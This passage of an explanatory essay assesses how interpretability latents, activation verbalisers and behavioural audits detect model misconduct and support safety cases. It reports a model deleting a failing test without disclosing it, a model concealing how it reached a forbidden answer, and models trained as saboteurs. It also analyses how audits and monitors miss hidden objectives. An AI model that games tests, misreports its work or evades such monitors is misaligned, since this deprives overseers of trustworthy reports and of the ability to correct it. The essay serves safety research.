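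This is stronger evidence than inactive latents usually provide, because latents for cheating and avoiding suspicion fired later in the same episode. The dictionary could detect some kinds of misconduct in this setting. But these latents fired once the model had the answer and was hiding how it got it. They might not fire when a model is planning a search for a forbidden answer. To test this, researchers would need episodes in which the model deliberately ran such a search.

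In another episode, the model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test and did not report the deletion. To look beyond the model's text, Anthropic used a second tool, an activation verbaliser, which is a language model trained to describe in words what an activation contains. On about 10% of the tokens, the verbaliser's descriptions referred to someone grading the work, which the model never mentioned.

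Latents for rule-breaking fired during the deletion, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They suspect that the dictionary was too small to learn one, which would make this a missing latent. Activation verbalisers sometimes produce false details, but Anthropic treats a concept that recurs in their output for many tokens as solid evidence. An auditor using only the dictionary could have concluded that the model was not thinking about a grader.

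### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 continues the automated monitoring of activations for unspoken awareness of misconduct and of tests, negative reactions, and motives for stopping tasks early. A separate section measures grader awareness, for which the Mythos Preview researchers found no latent, in both training and ordinary use. Anthropic concludes that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. This conclusion does not require a complete dictionary because it rests on something the researchers detected.

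Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, has about four pages analyzing the model's internals, compared with about 30 for Mythos Preview. This analysis is part of a section on how reliable the rest of the alignment assessment is. Anthropic reports no cases of overtly malicious action, long-term strategic deception or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It bases this on monitoring the model's behavior in use within the company, not on latents that failed to fire.

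In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

### What a safety case can use

A safety case is an argument that a developer has reduced a system's risks to an acceptable level, set out so that others can assess it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses two kinds of safety case for misalignment. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot cause the harm. In a control case, the developer argues that the safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it.

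A detection does not have to meet a high standard to challenge a safety case. Suppose a developer argues that Sonnet 4.5 is safe because it misbehaved on none of 100 honeypots. By the rule of three, its rate of misconduct on such prompts is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. The inhibition experiment casts doubt on applying that limit to real use, because the rate reached 8–9% when the researchers weakened the model's internal representation of a scenario as fake. Nobody steers the model in real use, so the higher figure does not predict its behaviour there, but it gives the developer a reason to build more realistic tests or to assume a higher rate.

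The latents that fired on training transcripts are a good reason to investigate the model, but they aren't enough to judge it. People still had to read the transcripts to find out whether the model had done something wrong, had only read about it, or had refused to do it.

An audit that finds nothing can support a safety case only if the developer has measured how often the audit misses problems in comparable cases, because that miss rate determines how much the result should lower the estimated risk. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) show how to measure this rate in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, although their audit looked only at behaviour. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and ran a shortened version of the company's usual audit on these and two harmless models. A human auditor, who did not know which models were which, worked with an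 automated agent.

The auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had produced incriminating transcripts for the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid this evidence. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Three detections out of three show, at 95% confidence, only that the audit's miss rate is below 63%, because an audit that misses 63% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row 5% of the time. To show that the miss rate is below 10%, researchers would need to test 29 saboteurs and miss none.

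The three saboteurs also made no special effort to avoid detection, so the results provide little evidence about models that do. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing subtler saboteurs, including some that hide their aims or recognise tests.

Researchers could run the same experiment with latents. They would have to fix the list of latents, the threshold and the review process in advance, and count the planted cases that the audit misses. Suppose it misses 2 of 60 cases in which a model falsifies test results. If the same audit then finds nothing in a similar model doing a similar task, that is good evidence that the model has not falsified test results. It is not evidence about blackmail or hidden objectives, because latents can have very different miss rates on other kinds of misconduct. Planted cases may also be easier to detect than problems that arise by themselves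 in training, if the training that plants them leaves unusually clear traces.

### Latents as one layer among several

Behavioural tests, which developers might prefer to audits that use latents, cannot establish some of what regulators want to know, according to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). The paper's review of 21 laws, standards and other governance instruments found a growing demand for evidence that models have no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during tests can produce the same results as a model that has none, so better scores do not provide that evidence. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests adequate for narrower matters, such as bias or whether a model has a certain ability.

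They propose that developers add evidence from inside the model. For a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", a developer would supply three things. The first is a linear probe that recognises the relevant requests, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new cases. The second is an experiment that disables components to identify which ones the refusals depend on. The third is a comparison showing that the probe's direction or those components emerged during safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the work and publish the outcome, even if the evidence failed.

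Latents are not on this list, and Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which latents performed worse than probes. Their argument against behavioural tests also applies to dictionaries. If a dictionary has no latent for a hidden objective, searching it can give the same result whether or not the model has that objective. A probe can also fail on an unfamiliar kind of lie, even if it reaches 0.95 on familiar ones.

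Seth and Sankarapu accept that their proposal might replace one weak form of assurance with another, but they hope that agreement between three kinds of evidence will make this less likely. They also concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself. Their pilot scheme allows only claims that a verifier can check on a set of test cases, so it could support the claim about refusals but not a general claim that a model has no hidden objectives.

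Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, also doubts that looking inside a model could show it is safe. He argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that the tools for doing so make errors, and the audits support this. The grader-awareness episode suggests that a latent was missing, and the Llama latent's label did not cover its new use.

His objection is to relying on interpretability, and a method that often misses problems can still be worth adding to others. If behavioural tests miss a share $m_b$ of problems, and latents miss a share $m_{l|b}$ of the problems that those tests miss, then the two together miss

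$$m_b \times m_{l|b}.$$

Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of problems and latents miss 70%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 14%. If the latents catch only problems that the tests also catch, the two together still miss 20%. If the latents catch every problem that the tests miss, the two together miss none. The latents miss 70% in all three cases, so their miss rate alone does not show whether they are worth adding to the tests.

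Latents may catch problems that behavioural tests miss. In Sonnet 4.5, they helped researchers find that a sense of being tested can affect behaviour even when the model does not mention it. Researchers could measure how often latents catch such problems by planting problems in many models, keeping only the models that pass a behavioural audit, and counting how many of those have a planted problem that the latents reveal.
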